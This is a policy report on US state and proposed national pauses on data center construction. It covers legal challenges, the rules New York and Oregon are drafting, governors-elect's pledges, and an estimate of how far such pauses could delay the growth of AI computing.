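Federal law preempts, or overrides, state law that conflicts with it, but Congress has not passed a general law on where companies can build data centers. Pat Parenteau, an emeritus professor at Vermont Law and Graduate School, told E&E News (*Trump goes to war with states over AI*) that no federal law categorically preempts state regulation of AI either.

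The Supreme Court has allowed a state to halt a technology that the federal government was promoting. In *Pacific Gas & Electric v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983), it upheld a California law that barred new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a way to dispose of their waste. Only the federal government could regulate the plants' radiation safety, but the Court accepted that California was acting out of concern about cost. New York has a similar defense, since Hochul's order cites electricity costs, water and air quality. A state that said it was pausing data centers to slow dangerous AI would have a weaker defense if Congress reserved AI safety regulation for the federal government.

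The Clean Air Act provides a narrower argument. In areas that meet federal air standards, an agency must grant or deny a permit for a major new source of pollution within a year of receiving a complete application. This deadline could help a data center with its own gas plant if a pause lasted more than a year, but not most sites that need only backup generators, which usually count as minor sources.

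### The Trump administration's approach

In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, that told the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, including on interstate commerce grounds. It also told agencies to consider withholding some grants from states with AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy.

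The order's exemption for data centers applies only to the administration's proposed legislation, which must not preempt state laws on "AI compute and data center infrastructure," apart from generally applicable permitting reforms. The exemption doesn't limit the task force. The order lists data center rules among the types of "State AI laws," and the task force could cite that as a reason to challenge them. It would still need to show a court that a pause violated the Constitution or a federal statute, because an executive order alone cannot override state law.

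The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026) asked Congress to stop states from regulating AI development but to preserve their zoning laws and their authority over where AI infrastructure is built. New York and Oregon are withholding environmental permits rather than zoning approval, so Congress would need to word the exemption carefully to protect their pauses.

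The Justice Department does not appear to have sued any state over a data center pause. Its first challenge to a state AI law after the December order concerned a Colorado law against discrimination by AI systems, according to LexisNexis (2026).

But the department has intervened to protect a data center. In June it asked a court to dismiss a lawsuit by the NAACP and other groups against Elon Musk's company xAI over gas turbines in Mississippi. It argued that the turbines powered a data center "critical to the economy" and the military, as Daly and Condon (2026) reported in *DOJ seeks to dismiss air pollution lawsuit against xAI data center*. Private groups brought that lawsuit, and the state had not tried to stop the project. To sue New York or Oregon, the department would have to argue against a state's use of its own permit powers.

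### What Congress could do

Congress could probably override the pauses, because data centers are part of interstate commerce. It could exempt them from certain state permits or let a federal agency approve them instead. Congress already limits local governments' power to refuse cell towers and requires them to decide on applications within a reasonable time. But under Supreme Court rulings such as *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), it cannot order state officials to carry out a federal program.

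The main proposals in Congress do not aim to overturn state pauses. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced bills that would impose a national pause. Representative Tom Barrett, a Michigan Republican, introduced a bill to stop federal agencies from overriding local decisions on data centers or using federal funds to influence them, according to WKAR's *Barrett legislation would bar federal override of local data center decisions* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson called a pause on data centers a "dangerous prospect" while appearing alongside Barrett the same week, so Republicans disagree about how much control states and towns should have.

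Two other bills concern who pays for the grid, and neither would make a state issue a permit. The House passed the Ratepayer Protection Act, which sets a standard that data centers of 100 MW or more should pay for the upgrades they need, but states would only have to consider adopting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *House passes act to make AI data centers pay for grid upgrades*. A bill from Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, would go much further by giving FERC sole authority over certain utilities' rates for data centers above 50 MW. Landsman says Washington would not set the rates, but *Rep. Landsman Plans One 'Mega' Data Center Bill for Next Congress* (Saxena, 2026) points out that the bill's text gives FERC the power to approve them.

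Democrats take control of Congress on January 3, 2027. Landsman plans to combine his proposals into one large bill, which would also cover water use and secrecy agreements.

### FERC and federal land

FERC's growing role in large-load connections poses little threat to the current pauses. FERC cannot issue the environmental permits that New York and Oregon are withholding, and it has little authority over ERCOT's grid in Texas. Elsewhere, it could come into conflict with a state whose governor tried to stop data centers from connecting to the interstate grid.

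FERC's authority is uncertain even over how large loads connect to the grid. In a December 2025 order to PJM, FERC acknowledged that states keep control over retail sales and the siting of power plants, according to JD Supra's *FERC Issues Order Clarifying Data Center and Large Load Interconnection Procedures*. The Department of Energy argued that federal rules for connecting large loads would respect those powers, according to the law firm White & Case. Latitude Media reported that FERC chose in June 2026 to issue orders to individual grid operators instead of proposing a national rule, and that such a rule would almost certainly have led to lawsuits over FERC's jurisdiction.

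Building on federal land may avoid local zoning, but it does not automatically avoid a state's environmental permits. In *California Coastal Commission v. Granite Rock* (1987), the Supreme Court held that California could require a permit from a company mining in a national forest. The Court said the state could apply environmental regulation there, but assumed it could not apply land use planning. A pause on air permits could therefore apply to a private data center on federal land.

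The federal government has another option if it owns the source of pollution. The Clean Air Act generally requires federal facilities to follow state air rules, but the president can exempt many of them for a year at a time if doing so is in the "paramount interest of the United States." This could matter at OpenAI's planned campus in Ohio, where the federal government will own the gas plants and the governor-elect supports a pause.

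## Do pauses expire, get extended or become permanent rules?

No state data center pause has yet reached its planned end, so older pauses are the best evidence of how they end. Singapore, Amsterdam and Ireland replaced temporary limits with permanent rules, while New York let a 2022 pause on cryptocurrency mining expire. The current pauses will probably lead to permanent rules in New York and Oregon, though perhaps later than planned. Permanent rules are less certain in Texas, which ended its permit halt in November before adopting any new rules, and in states where a new governor will need the other party's votes.

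### How earlier pauses ended

Singapore stopped approving new data centers in 2019, when existing ones used about 7% of its electricity. It lifted the pause in January 2022, but companies now compete for a fixed amount of capacity instead of applying openly as before. In 2023 the government chose four winners to share about 80 MW, and in 2024 it announced plans for at least 300 MW more. Lifting the pause therefore did little for a company that wanted to build a 500 MW campus.

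Amsterdam and the neighboring municipality of Haarlemmermeer paused new data centers in July 2019 and lifted the pause about a year later. Amsterdam then confined them to certain areas, set efficiency standards and capped the growth in their power use. It has since tightened its policy further.

In November 2021, Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to consider whether the local grid had room for each proposed data center and whether the site could supply its own power. The national grid operator, EirGrid, then indicated that it could offer no new connections around Dublin until about 2028. The regulator adopted a lasting policy in December 2025. New data centers must have enough generation or storage, on site or nearby, to match their demand, and must get most of their energy from renewable sources.

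New York's earlier pause, by contrast, expired, and no permanent ban replaced it. In November 2022 Governor Hochul signed a law that imposed a two-year pause on air permits for fossil fuel plants supplying cryptocurrency mines on site and ordered an environmental study. The pause ended in November 2024, before the state had finished the study.

That pause ended because the law gave it a fixed length. Hochul's 2026 order ties the data center pause to finishing a study, so a late study would extend the pause. Four cases are too few to show what usually happens, and pauses that simply expire get less attention than those that lead to new rules.

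### The rules New York is drafting

New York began work on its rules before it paused any permits. The New York Public Service Commission's *Interconnection Reforms for Large Loads* (2026) opened a proceeding in February on how to connect very large customers without raising other customers' rates. The commission's staff must propose a full set of changes by February 12, 2027, according to National Law Review's *New York Executive Order Pauses Discretionary Data Center Permitting Pending Environmental Review* (2026). The staff are also considering a fund through which data centers would help pay for the grid.

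The pause depends on the environmental study. The commission published a draft scope, or plan, for the study on September 17. It covers water, air quality, wildlife, farmland, noise, public health and electricity costs, according to FingerLakes1.com's *New York data center review will examine utility costs* (2026).

The environmental law group Earthjustice and other organizations told the commission in November that this scope was too narrow. In readMedia's *Protect New Yorkers From AI Data Centers!* (2026), Earthjustice complained that the draft neglected energy bills, water and noise, although the draft does mention them. The groups' stronger objection is that the study would focus on the effects of changing how data centers connect to the grid, rather than on all the effects of the data centers themselves.

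The groups also object to the baseline, the scenario against which the state would measure those effects. The draft compares the new rules with the existing ones, and the groups want it to also compare them with a New York that allows no new data centers. Suppose 3,000 MW of data centers would open under either set of rules. The new rules would add no demand by the first comparison but 3,000 MW by the second.

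They also want the state to consider requiring a permit for every new or expanding data center, because even some of the largest can be designed to avoid needing state permits. The current pause does not stop those projects. New York City also submitted comments, which Earthjustice described as similar to its own. The passage Earthjustice quoted is milder. In it, the city asks the commission to clarify parts of the scope so that the study properly covers reliability, water and cumulative effects.

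If the study stays narrow, the state could finish it without enough evidence to set new standards for air and water permits. The Department of Environmental Conservation might then resume issuing permits under much the same standards as before, while the utility commission adopted new rules on grid costs.

### New York's $1 million per megawatt

Hochul's administration has already finished one part of its plan, a guide for towns negotiating with developers. The guide recommends that developers invest at least $1 million in the community for each megawatt of demand, or at least $500 million for a 500 MW data center. That is about 3% of the cost of building and equipping the data center, at $30 billion per gigawatt.

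The payment is voluntary. Infobae's *Nueva York fija en USD 1 millón por megavatio la inversión comunitaria* (2026) explains that towns and developers would negotiate the schedule and structure of the payments, which could fund roads, water systems, housing, schools or child care. The guide recommends annual reports on jobs, water and energy use, and limiting secrecy agreements to trade secrets and commercially sensitive information.

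CNA's *New York proposes $1 million per megawatt community investment for data centers* quotes Hope Knight, the head of the state's development agency, as saying that data centers "are not major local job generators." This is the main argument for the payment, since a town that gets few permanent jobs from a data center needs another reason to accept it.

When the state published an outline in July, the law firm Hodgson Russ noted in *New York State Issues Data Center Community Investment Framework Policy Outline* (2026) that it was unclear whether the guide would become part of state regulations. Unless it does, a town can accept less than $1 million per MW. But the guide doesn't expire with the pause, and it gives small towns a starting figure when they negotiate with much larger companies.

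New York Governor Hochul wants to go further. She says data centers should get no tax breaks and should be built only in communities that want them, according to WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan*. Her office's *First Statewide Moratorium on New Hyperscale Data Centers* said she would ask the legislature to repeal the sales tax exemption for very large sites.

The legislature's stricter bill would create permanent requirements sooner. WXXI News reports that, besides imposing a one-year pause, the bill would require data centers to produce their own energy, some of it renewable. Hochul has said that, whatever she decides about the bill, data centers must either bring their own power or pay more for electricity.

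### Oregon's recommendations

Oregon has more detailed proposals. In early December, an advisory committee appointed by Governor Kotek presented its recommendations to legislators after 11 months of work. Baumhardt, in *Oregon Governor’s Advisers Recommend More Regulations, Smaller Tax Breaks For Data Centers*, lists the main ones:

| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Location | No data centers on the two best classes of farmland, or within 1,500 feet of neighborhoods, schools or churches |
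| Energy | 100% clean energy, and fees to help modernize the grid |
| Backup generators | Only renewable diesel by 2028 and no diesel generators by 2029 |
| Property tax | Waivers half as long as the current 5 to 15 years, with a payment to schools equal to 30% of the waived tax |
| Equipment incentives | Initial purchases only, not replacements |
| Secrecy | No nondisclosure agreements with local governments, and disclosure of the parent company |

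The generator rule could affect AI data centers more than the pause does. The pause delays a new site until July 2027, but the rule would require companies to find another source for hundreds of megawatts of backup power by 2029. Limiting incentives to initial purchases would also be expensive for AI companies, because they replace their chips every few years.

These are only recommendations, and lawmakers have drafted more than a dozen proposals of their own. Kotek expects the legislature to pass rules on energy, water and land use within the first 60 days of the session that begins in January. That would leave about three months before the pauses end on July 1, and a quick agreement might end them sooner.

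Oregon has adopted one permanent rule during the pause. Its utility commission approved a tariff for new data centers of 20 MW or more in Pacific Power's service territory. From January 1, 2027, these data centers must sign long-term contracts and pay the full cost of their service, according to T&D World's *Pacific Power Data Center Tariff*. The tariff implements a 2025 state law, so the commission would probably have approved it even without the pause.

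### What the winning governors promised

Several candidates who supported pauses won governor's races on November 3, 2026. Democrats took the office from Republicans in Texas, Georgia, Ohio, Iowa and Nevada, according to The National's *Democrats’ midterm gains put US data centre boom under pressure* (2026). The table lists the pledges of five governors-elect who support a pause, as reported by Thomas, the Associated Press and KRWG's *New Mexico lawmakers draft data center ground rules for 2027 session* (2026).

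| State | Governor-elect | Takes office in 2027 | Pledge | Legislature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Mexico | Deb Haaland | January 1 | An order on the first day, lasting until the state adopts "clear and transparent accountability measures" | Democratic |
| Wisconsin | David Crowley | January 4 | Supports a pause and an end to the sales tax exemption | Democratic |
| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms | January 11 | "A pause on all new construction" | Democrats appear to have won the House |
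| Ohio | Amy Acton | January 11 | "A conditional moratorium" | Republican |
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa | January 19 | No new data centers or approvals "until we can pass laws to protect Texans" | Republicans hold the Senate 19–12 |

A governor may be able to start a pause alone, but new laws need the legislature. This matters most in Texas, where Hinojosa's pause would depend on laws that a Republican Senate must also pass. The Texas legislature normally meets for 140 days every two years, so if the two sides don't agree by the end of May 2027, they would have to wait until 2029 for the next regular session. Hinojosa could instead call a special session, which might not produce new rules, or end the pause without a law.

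Hinojosa has also described a narrower policy that would allow some projects to proceed. According to the Associated Press, she said she would block a permit if the data center was a bad deal for Texans or if residents had no say in it.

Acton's pledge is closer to permanent requirements than to a pause. Data centers in Ohio would have to use union labor, pay all their utility costs and supply their own energy. Developers that met these conditions could build. Thomas notes that Acton has not said whether she would impose the requirements by executive order.

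In Georgia, if Bottoms means her wording literally, it goes further than any current state pause because it could stop projects that already have permits. Democrats also won a 3–2 majority on the commission that regulates Georgia Power, so they can change the utility's terms for data centers without a new law.

Crowley opposed any pause at first but changed position under pressure from a Republican opponent who took a harder line. After the election, Crowley told the Associated Press that the proposals under discussion included more disclosure, community support for each project, and protection from energy costs.

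### Why the counts of governors differ

Thomas counts nine states where the governor or governor-elect has promised or imposed a pause. Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) counts 12 supporters of bans or pauses among the 34 winners declared by November 4. Its figures by party imply that these were 11 Democrats and one Republican.

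The two counts measure different things. Thomas requires a promise or an action, while Data Center Watch looks for support in a candidate's public statements and groups bans with pauses. It also counts candidates for Congress who support only local pauses. If it applied the same rule to governors, it would count a governor who only backed a town's right to pause data centers. Thomas's nine could also include a governor who was not on the ballot.

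Thomas's count is therefore the better guide to where new state pauses might begin, but it doesn't distinguish among Acton's conditions, Haaland's promised order and Oregon's existing pauses.

### Ballot measures and polls

Voters also approved nearly all the local restrictions on the ballot. The polling firm Redbud Consulting tracked 47 measures in 12 states, and 44 of the 45 with complete results passed, the Associated Press reported. The election database Ballotpedia counted at least 41 measures in 10 states. Both counted 21 in Ohio, so they must differ on which measures to include in other states.

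Opponents are most likely to organize a vote where a project is already unpopular, so the 44 wins do not mean that 98% of American towns would vote the same way. But about three quarters of voters nationwide also oppose a new data center in their community, according to the AP Voter Poll.

New Yorkers supported Hochul's pause by two to one in an August poll by Siena University, but few voters treat data centers as a priority. In an October Quinnipiac University poll of likely New York voters, 2% named AI data centers as the most important issue in the governor's race, compared with 22% for the economy and 19% for the cost of living, WXXI News reported.

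The AP Voter Poll found that about a quarter of voters nationwide considered AI data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress. This is consistent with the 2% in New York, because a voter can call several issues crucial but can name only one as most important. Some voters who named the cost of living may also have been thinking about electricity bills.

Campaigns treated the issue as important, spending more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers. Democrats outspent Republicans by more than three to one. Politicians also changed positions quickly. Abbott called Texas "the epicenter of AI development" in November 2025 and halted permits ten months later. Cindy Holscher, the Democratic nominee for governor of Kansas, voted for data center tax incentives as a state senator before backing a pause, according to Heatmap News' *Should You Trust a Politician's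 Pivot on Data Centers?* (2026).

Politicians who changed their minds before an election could change them again. Micaela Lara Cadena, a New Mexico legislator who proposed a pause in July, told KRWG she worried that colleagues would lose interest now that the election was over. Ending a pause without new rules would still be risky for a governor while most voters oppose data centers near their homes. But if few voters follow the details, companies may find it easier to weaken the new rules than to end the pause.

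### Why pauses might be extended

Writing the rules can take longer than the pause. New Mexico legislators are considering an 18-month pause, but Kristina Ortez, who is helping to draft the rules, told KRWG that rulemaking could take 18 to 24 months. Even if both started on the same day, the pause could end six months before the rules were ready. The state would then have to extend the pause or let developers apply under the old rules. Haaland's version would avoid the gap by lasting until the rules are ready, but developers would not know when it would end.

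New Mexico's legislators based their proposal partly on Maine's bill, which also had an 18-month pause. Maine's governor vetoed that bill because it did not exempt a project in one small town.

In New York, supporters of a thorough review are asking for steps that could delay it and so prolong the pause. In October, 56 state legislators asked for 120 days of public comment and five hearings on the draft scope. A 120-day comment period starting on September 17 would end on January 15, halfway through the pause, and the state would still have to settle the scope and complete the study. Earthjustice has also requested a second technical conference because speakers at the first assumed that fossil fuels would power data centers until sometime between 2035 and 2040, according to readMedia's *Experts and Advocates Tell Hochul* (2026).

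Illinois legislators have moved slowly on data centers even though one party controls the legislature. A 638-page bill failed in the spring session and stalled again in the fall. When asked what remained to be settled, its House sponsor, Robyn Gabel, replied "everything," according to Capitol News Illinois' *Data center inaction* (2026). A 48-page alternative left out many of the most disputed energy and water provisions. Negotiators now hope to have new language by December 18. Illinois has no statewide pause, so developers can keep applying for permits in the meantime.

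Arizona may make a temporary measure permanent. The state suspended its data center tax exemption for three years, and Governor Katie Hobbs's spokesman said Democrats would try to make the suspension permanent, according to Boan in *Arizona Democrats call for data center moratorium in 2027*. Attorney General Kris Mayes also called for a pause on new data centers during her reelection campaign. Mayes and representatives of Hobbs and the incoming Senate president said the legislature would take up the proposal in January.

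### A ban, or time to write better rules?

Opponents argue that a pause with an uncertain end amounts to a ban. A developer can plan around a one-year delay, but will have trouble persuading a lender or a customer to commit to a site with no opening date. Bruce Blakeman, Hochul's Republican opponent, called her pause a ban and asked why she had not worked out a policy in her previous four years in office. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, told the Associated Press that communities could lose tax revenue and payments from technology companies.

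This argument is strongest where the pause depends on a law that may never pass, as Hinojosa's would in Texas. It is weaker in Oregon, where the pause has an end date, the recommendations are detailed and the governor wants a vote by spring. The rules could also differ between states. After the elections, the investment bank Morgan Stanley said that new state regulations could divide the country into places open to new data centers and places that are not, the Associated Press reported.

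Some in the industry accept that a pause can be useful. Julie Samuels, who heads the trade group Tech:NYC, called Hochul's position "pretty moderate" and an attempt to find a way forward. She was comparing it with the legislature's stricter bill, so her comment doesn't show that the group would have chosen a pause over none. *NY Doesn't Need a Moratorium to Say No to Data Centers*, by the central New York business group CenterState CEO, argues that the state needs clear, enforceable rules but not a pause.

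The experience of New York and Oregon supports that argument in one respect, since both states began working on rules months before they paused permits. A pause adds protection against a rush of applications under the old rules. Arizona lacked that protection when it announced it would suspend its tax exemption. According to Mayes, the state approved 107 applications before the suspension took effect.

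A state could also discourage a rush by applying its new rules to existing data centers, as Ortez has suggested for New Mexico. Developers would then gain less by applying early, and the state would have less need for a pause. This could work for rules on energy costs, clean power and reporting, but not for Oregon's proposed limits on location, because a data center built on good farmland before the rule took effect would still be there.

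## Does control over power and permits give control over AI?

A government that controls power and permits can slow the growth of AI computing, but it cannot directly control which models companies train or how they use them. The slowdown would also be modest unless most of the country took part. If a fifth of the computing due worldwide in one year arrived late, the world's total computing would fall less than two months behind schedule. Governments gain more influence from threatening a delay than from the delay itself, because companies lose so much by waiting. So far, states have used that influence to seek lower bills, cleaner air and local investment rather than safer AI.

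### Why computing is easier to control than software

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments can govern AI through its hardware. Companies build AI from data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and hard to take back, but computing power requires physical chips.

Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties of computing power could let governments see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets to build it, and enforce rules against reckless projects. Computing power is detectable, because training a leading model takes thousands of specialized chips in a large data center that uses a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a government can keep chips from a particular user. It is quantifiable, because officials can measure how much of it a company has. Its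 supply is also concentrated, so a government can regulate it through the few companies that dominate key steps in making the chips.

The argument for governing AI through computing power is mainly about chips, and it applies only partly to power and permits. Detection works well for both. A 500 MW data center needs a grid connection or its own power plant, and its cooling equipment shows up in satellite images. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* covers 86 sites with about 44% of the world's AI computing, even though Epoch AI has no legal power to demand records. A regulator with that power could find many of the remaining sites.

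Measuring power use is less helpful, because megawatts are only a rough guide to computing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI tripled its data center power in both 2024 and 2025, but that its computing grew about fourfold each year as chips improved, so each megawatt supported about a third more computing every year. Megawatts also don't show what the computing is for. One 500 MW data center could be training a model that can carry out cyberattacks while another answers questions from a bank's customers, and both would need the same permits.

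Even the share of a building that companies use for AI is hard to define. A Senate bill would apply special tax rules to data centers where AI accounts for at least 20% of use. The bill does not specify whether to measure floor space, chips or electricity, according to King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026).

A state that refuses a permit keeps a company from building in one location, but the company can still rent computing, use its existing sites or build elsewhere. A chip export ban is harder to avoid because it applies to the chips rather than to a site. Control over permits is also less concentrated than the supply of chips. Nvidia's chips provide over 60% of the world's AI computing, and Google's and Amazon's provide much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. But 50 states and thousands of local governments issue permits, so a developer can apply to another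 if one refuses.

Some of the more precise controls that Sastry and colleagues discuss would limit how many chips a company can link together, or require several parties to approve a risky training run. A permit office can't do either by measuring power demand. But it can affect the overall pace of AI development and where companies do it, and the paper also lists both as possible uses of control over computing.

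### The national pause bills

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to use a moratorium on AI data centers to force Congress to regulate AI itself. Sanders introduced a bill in March 2026 that he called a "reasonable pause" in AI development to keep humanity safe (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). Ocasio-Cortez introduced the House version on June 24 with nine cosponsors (Office of Rep. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, 2026).

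The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would bar anyone from starting or continuing to build or upgrade an AI data center until Congress had passed certain laws. The bill covers any site that develops or runs AI models "at scale," which it does not define. It also covers sites above 20 megawatts that either can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single server rack or cool their hardware with liquid. An inspector could check these features without knowing what software the site runs. But a supercomputer for climate research could have the same features, and the bill has no research exemption like New York's.

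The pause would last until Congress expressly ended it. Congress would first have to require federal approval of AI products before release, to ensure they were safe and did not threaten "the future of humanity." It would also have to pass laws to prevent AI from displacing workers and to share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centers could not raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, and they would need local consent and union jobs.

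The state pauses end on terms unrelated to AI safety. New York's ends after an environmental study, Oregon's ends on a set date, and the remaining Texas halt ends after an audit of power, water and local effects. New York could therefore resume issuing permits without any new rule on AI models. The national pause, by contrast, would continue even if every data center ran on clean power and paid all its own costs.

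The national bill would also stop more work than the state pauses, which mostly spare projects that already have their permits. It would halt the AI projects among the 56.7 GW of data centers under construction. Its ban on upgrades could prevent companies from replacing old chips with better ones, since its definition of a data center includes the server racks.

But existing data centers could keep running, and a company could still train a more dangerous model in one after the bill passed. The Department of Energy would publish quarterly reports on each AI data center's finances, water, energy, emissions, noise and jobs, and could use subpoenas and inspections to check the information. The required reports would not cover the AI models, which the bill would affect only through the laws it is meant to force Congress to pass.

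The bill also bans exports of chips and other computing hardware for large-scale AI to countries without comparable laws. Few if any countries have laws that match its long list, so the ban would block most such exports. It may be a more powerful tool than the construction pause because it uses the concentrated chip supply that Sastry and colleagues identified. It would still be hard to enforce. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, faces allegations that it helped provide restricted chips to China under the existing rules.

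The bill had little support in Congress before the November elections. Most lawmakers in both parties had rejected the idea when Sanders introduced it, according to *Lawmakers push a bill to impose an AI data center moratorium* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that this had not changed by July.

Support has since grown. Republican Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri called for a national pause in November, according to Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026). On November 17, a group of House Democrats urged Congress to pass the Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez bill. They included Jim McGovern, the top Democrat on the Rules Committee, and two members-elect, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026).

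Lau and colleagues report that Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. President Trump, whose administration wants more data centers, could also veto the bill, and overriding him would take two thirds of each chamber. The bill is therefore unlikely to become law before 2029 without substantial Republican support.

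Its supporters also have different aims. At the November event, McGovern accused the White House of ignoring warnings about AI, while Chellie Pingree of Maine talked about energy costs, the grid, pollution and health. A company that supplied its own clean power could answer many of Pingree's objections without changing its models.

### How far a pause could set AI back

The effect of a delay depends on how fast the world's AI computing capacity is growing. According to Epoch AI, the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Total capacity has grown a little faster, tripling in 2025 by another Epoch AI estimate. If annual additions keep growing 2.5-fold, the total will grow about 2.7-fold in 2026 and 2.6-fold in 2027, so 2.5-fold a year is a reasonable approximation for the next few years.

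Suppose the world has 1 unit of AI computing at the start of a year, and companies plan to add 1.5 units by the end, for a total of 2.5. If a fifth of the addition (0.3 units) is delayed past the end of the year, the total reaches 2.2. On the original schedule, it would have reached that level about 10.3 months into the year, so the lag is about 1.7 months. If *f* is the share delayed, the lag in months is 12 × (1 − ln(2.5 − 1.5*f*) ÷ ln 2.5).

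| Share of the year's additions that slips | Total at year-end | Lag | Lag if the total would have tripled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.35 | 0.8 months | 0.8 months |
| 20% | 2.20 | 1.7 months | 1.6 months |
| 32% | 2.02 | 2.8 months | 2.6 months |
| 50% | 1.75 | 4.7 months | 4.4 months |
| 78% | 1.33 | 8.3 months | 8.0 months |

The 32% row is a rough upper estimate for a pause in all nine states where the governor or governor-elect supports one. Those states have 41% of the country's planned capacity, and Lacalle (2026), in *Data Center Moratorium Madness Is Beijing’s Biggest Gift*, puts the US share of new AI computing at 78% in the first half of 2026. Multiplying the two gives 32%. The real share would probably be lower, because some projects already have their permits. The effect would also take years to appear, since a project that can't get a permit today might not have opened until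 2029.

The 78% row represents a national pause that stops all new AI computing in the United States for a year. Such a pause could take effect much sooner because the bill would halt projects already under construction.

If a fifth of each year's new computing arrives a year late, total computing stays 1.7 months behind and can catch up when the delays end. But if that fifth never arrives and the total grows only 2.2-fold a year, the lag increases by 1.7 months every year.

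An individual company could fall much further behind. Losing half of one year's additions would set OpenAI back about four months at its recent growth rate of about fourfold a year. A rival with sites in other states might lose nothing.

These figures measure computing, not what AI can do. Better algorithms let companies build more capable models with the same computing, so a company could keep improving its models during a pause. But researchers also need computing to test new algorithms, so a shortage could slow algorithmic progress too.

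Under a state pause, companies could still upgrade the chips at their existing sites. A company short of chips could also use more of them for training and fewer for serving customers, who would then face higher prices or tighter limits. The companies with the most advanced models could also rent more computing power. They don't use most of the world's AI computing today, as Epoch AI points out, so they could outbid other users and keep developing new models at nearly the same pace.

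The estimate also assumes that delayed computing is not installed somewhere else. Total computing worldwide may not fall behind if a company sends its chips abroad while a US site waits for a permit, or if chips are scarcer than sites. These omissions mostly suggest that a state pause would delay the most advanced AI by less than the table shows.

### Arguments for using a pause

Sanders argues that Congress is far behind in understanding AI and that a pause would give it time to catch up. A full national pause might provide about eight months of extra time for every year it lasted, if the chips did not go abroad. The state pauses would provide a couple of months at most, and officials are using that time to write rules on electricity, water and land.

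The Sanders bill quotes two heads of AI companies, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, in support of slowing down. But both said they would support it if other countries did the same, so their statements are weak evidence for a pause in the United States alone.

*Stop the AI Build-Out, Start the Fight* (2026), an article in the socialist magazine Jacobin, calls a pause "the only leverage we have" to force democratic control of AI. This argument doesn't depend on a pause slowing AI much, because even a short delay is expensive for the companies.

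Companies have little reason to offer more than a state asks for. OpenAI's promises to Texas covered power and water, which were among Governor Abbott's concerns. A state that wanted companies to test their models or protect them from theft would have to ask for that, because a company can meet demands about power and water without changing the AI it builds.

The writer and organizer Astra Taylor told The New Republic that Americans are frustrated partly because companies build data centers without residents' knowledge or consent. Most people cannot vote on what a company trains or releases, so a permit hearing is one of the few places where they can vote down part of the AI industry.

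However, a data center's models also affect people who live far from it. A town might approve a site for the tax revenue or refuse one because of the noise, and neither decision shows whether the public wants the AI. In *The Fight Against AI Data Centers Is Important*, Schneier and Sanders (2026) worry that a focus on buildings obscures the larger problem of AI companies' wealth and political power. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) They still welcome the local debates but argue for going beyond data centers.

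### Arguments against

Matt Hasan, an economist and AI strategist, told Newsweek that Hawley had identified a real problem with electricity costs but that a national pause was "a blunt and economically costly response." Hasan would instead make developers pay the extra costs they cause. That would protect other customers without stopping useful projects, but it would do nothing about dangerous models.

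Cy McNeill of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, warned that a pause would limit internet capacity, slow critical services and eliminate hundreds of thousands of jobs. The Sanders bill partly avoids this objection by covering only AI data centers, so a company could still build an ordinary site with air-cooled, low-power racks. The objection applies more to the state pauses, which generally don't distinguish AI from other computing.

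A pause could also exempt projects that meet certain standards. Senator Raphael Warnock of Georgia supports a statewide pause that would let projects proceed if they did not raise bills, cause pollution or involve secret deals. This would be more selective, but it would exempt any data center that met those standards, regardless of what models it trained.

A city or county pause may push data centers into a neighboring area with weaker protections, according to the AI Now Institute's *North Star Data Center Policy Toolkit* (2026). The institute supports pauses and sees this risk as a reason to adopt them statewide or across a region. State or national pauses could likewise push projects to other states or countries, though there is little evidence so far that state pauses have done so.

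Moving a data center to another state affects AI safety only if that state has weaker rules on AI. Moving it abroad could matter more, because the US government might lose its ability to inspect the site or stop a training run. The Sanders bill tries to prevent this with its export ban, but the state pauses cannot restrict exports.

**A pause could favor companies that have already built data centers.** Jacobin's *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (2026) argues from the left that a pause meant to stop the concentration of wealth would probably make it worse. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle already own 71% of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. During a pause they could keep using it or rent it out at higher prices, while a new competitor could not build its own.

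Their share rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, before any state paused permits, so allowing construction doesn't prevent concentration either. The national bill would reduce the advantage somewhat by stopping upgrades at existing sites, and it would require laws that share AI companies' wealth. State pauses do neither, so they are more likely to favor established companies, at least until new sites open elsewhere.

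Interior Secretary Doug Burgum compared a national pause to waving a "surrender flag" to China, and Democratic Senator John Fetterman of Pennsylvania agreed. Lacalle argues that the United States has far more AI computing but could lose its lead by adding it too slowly. China can build a 100 MW data center in less than 12 months, while the United States takes about 24.

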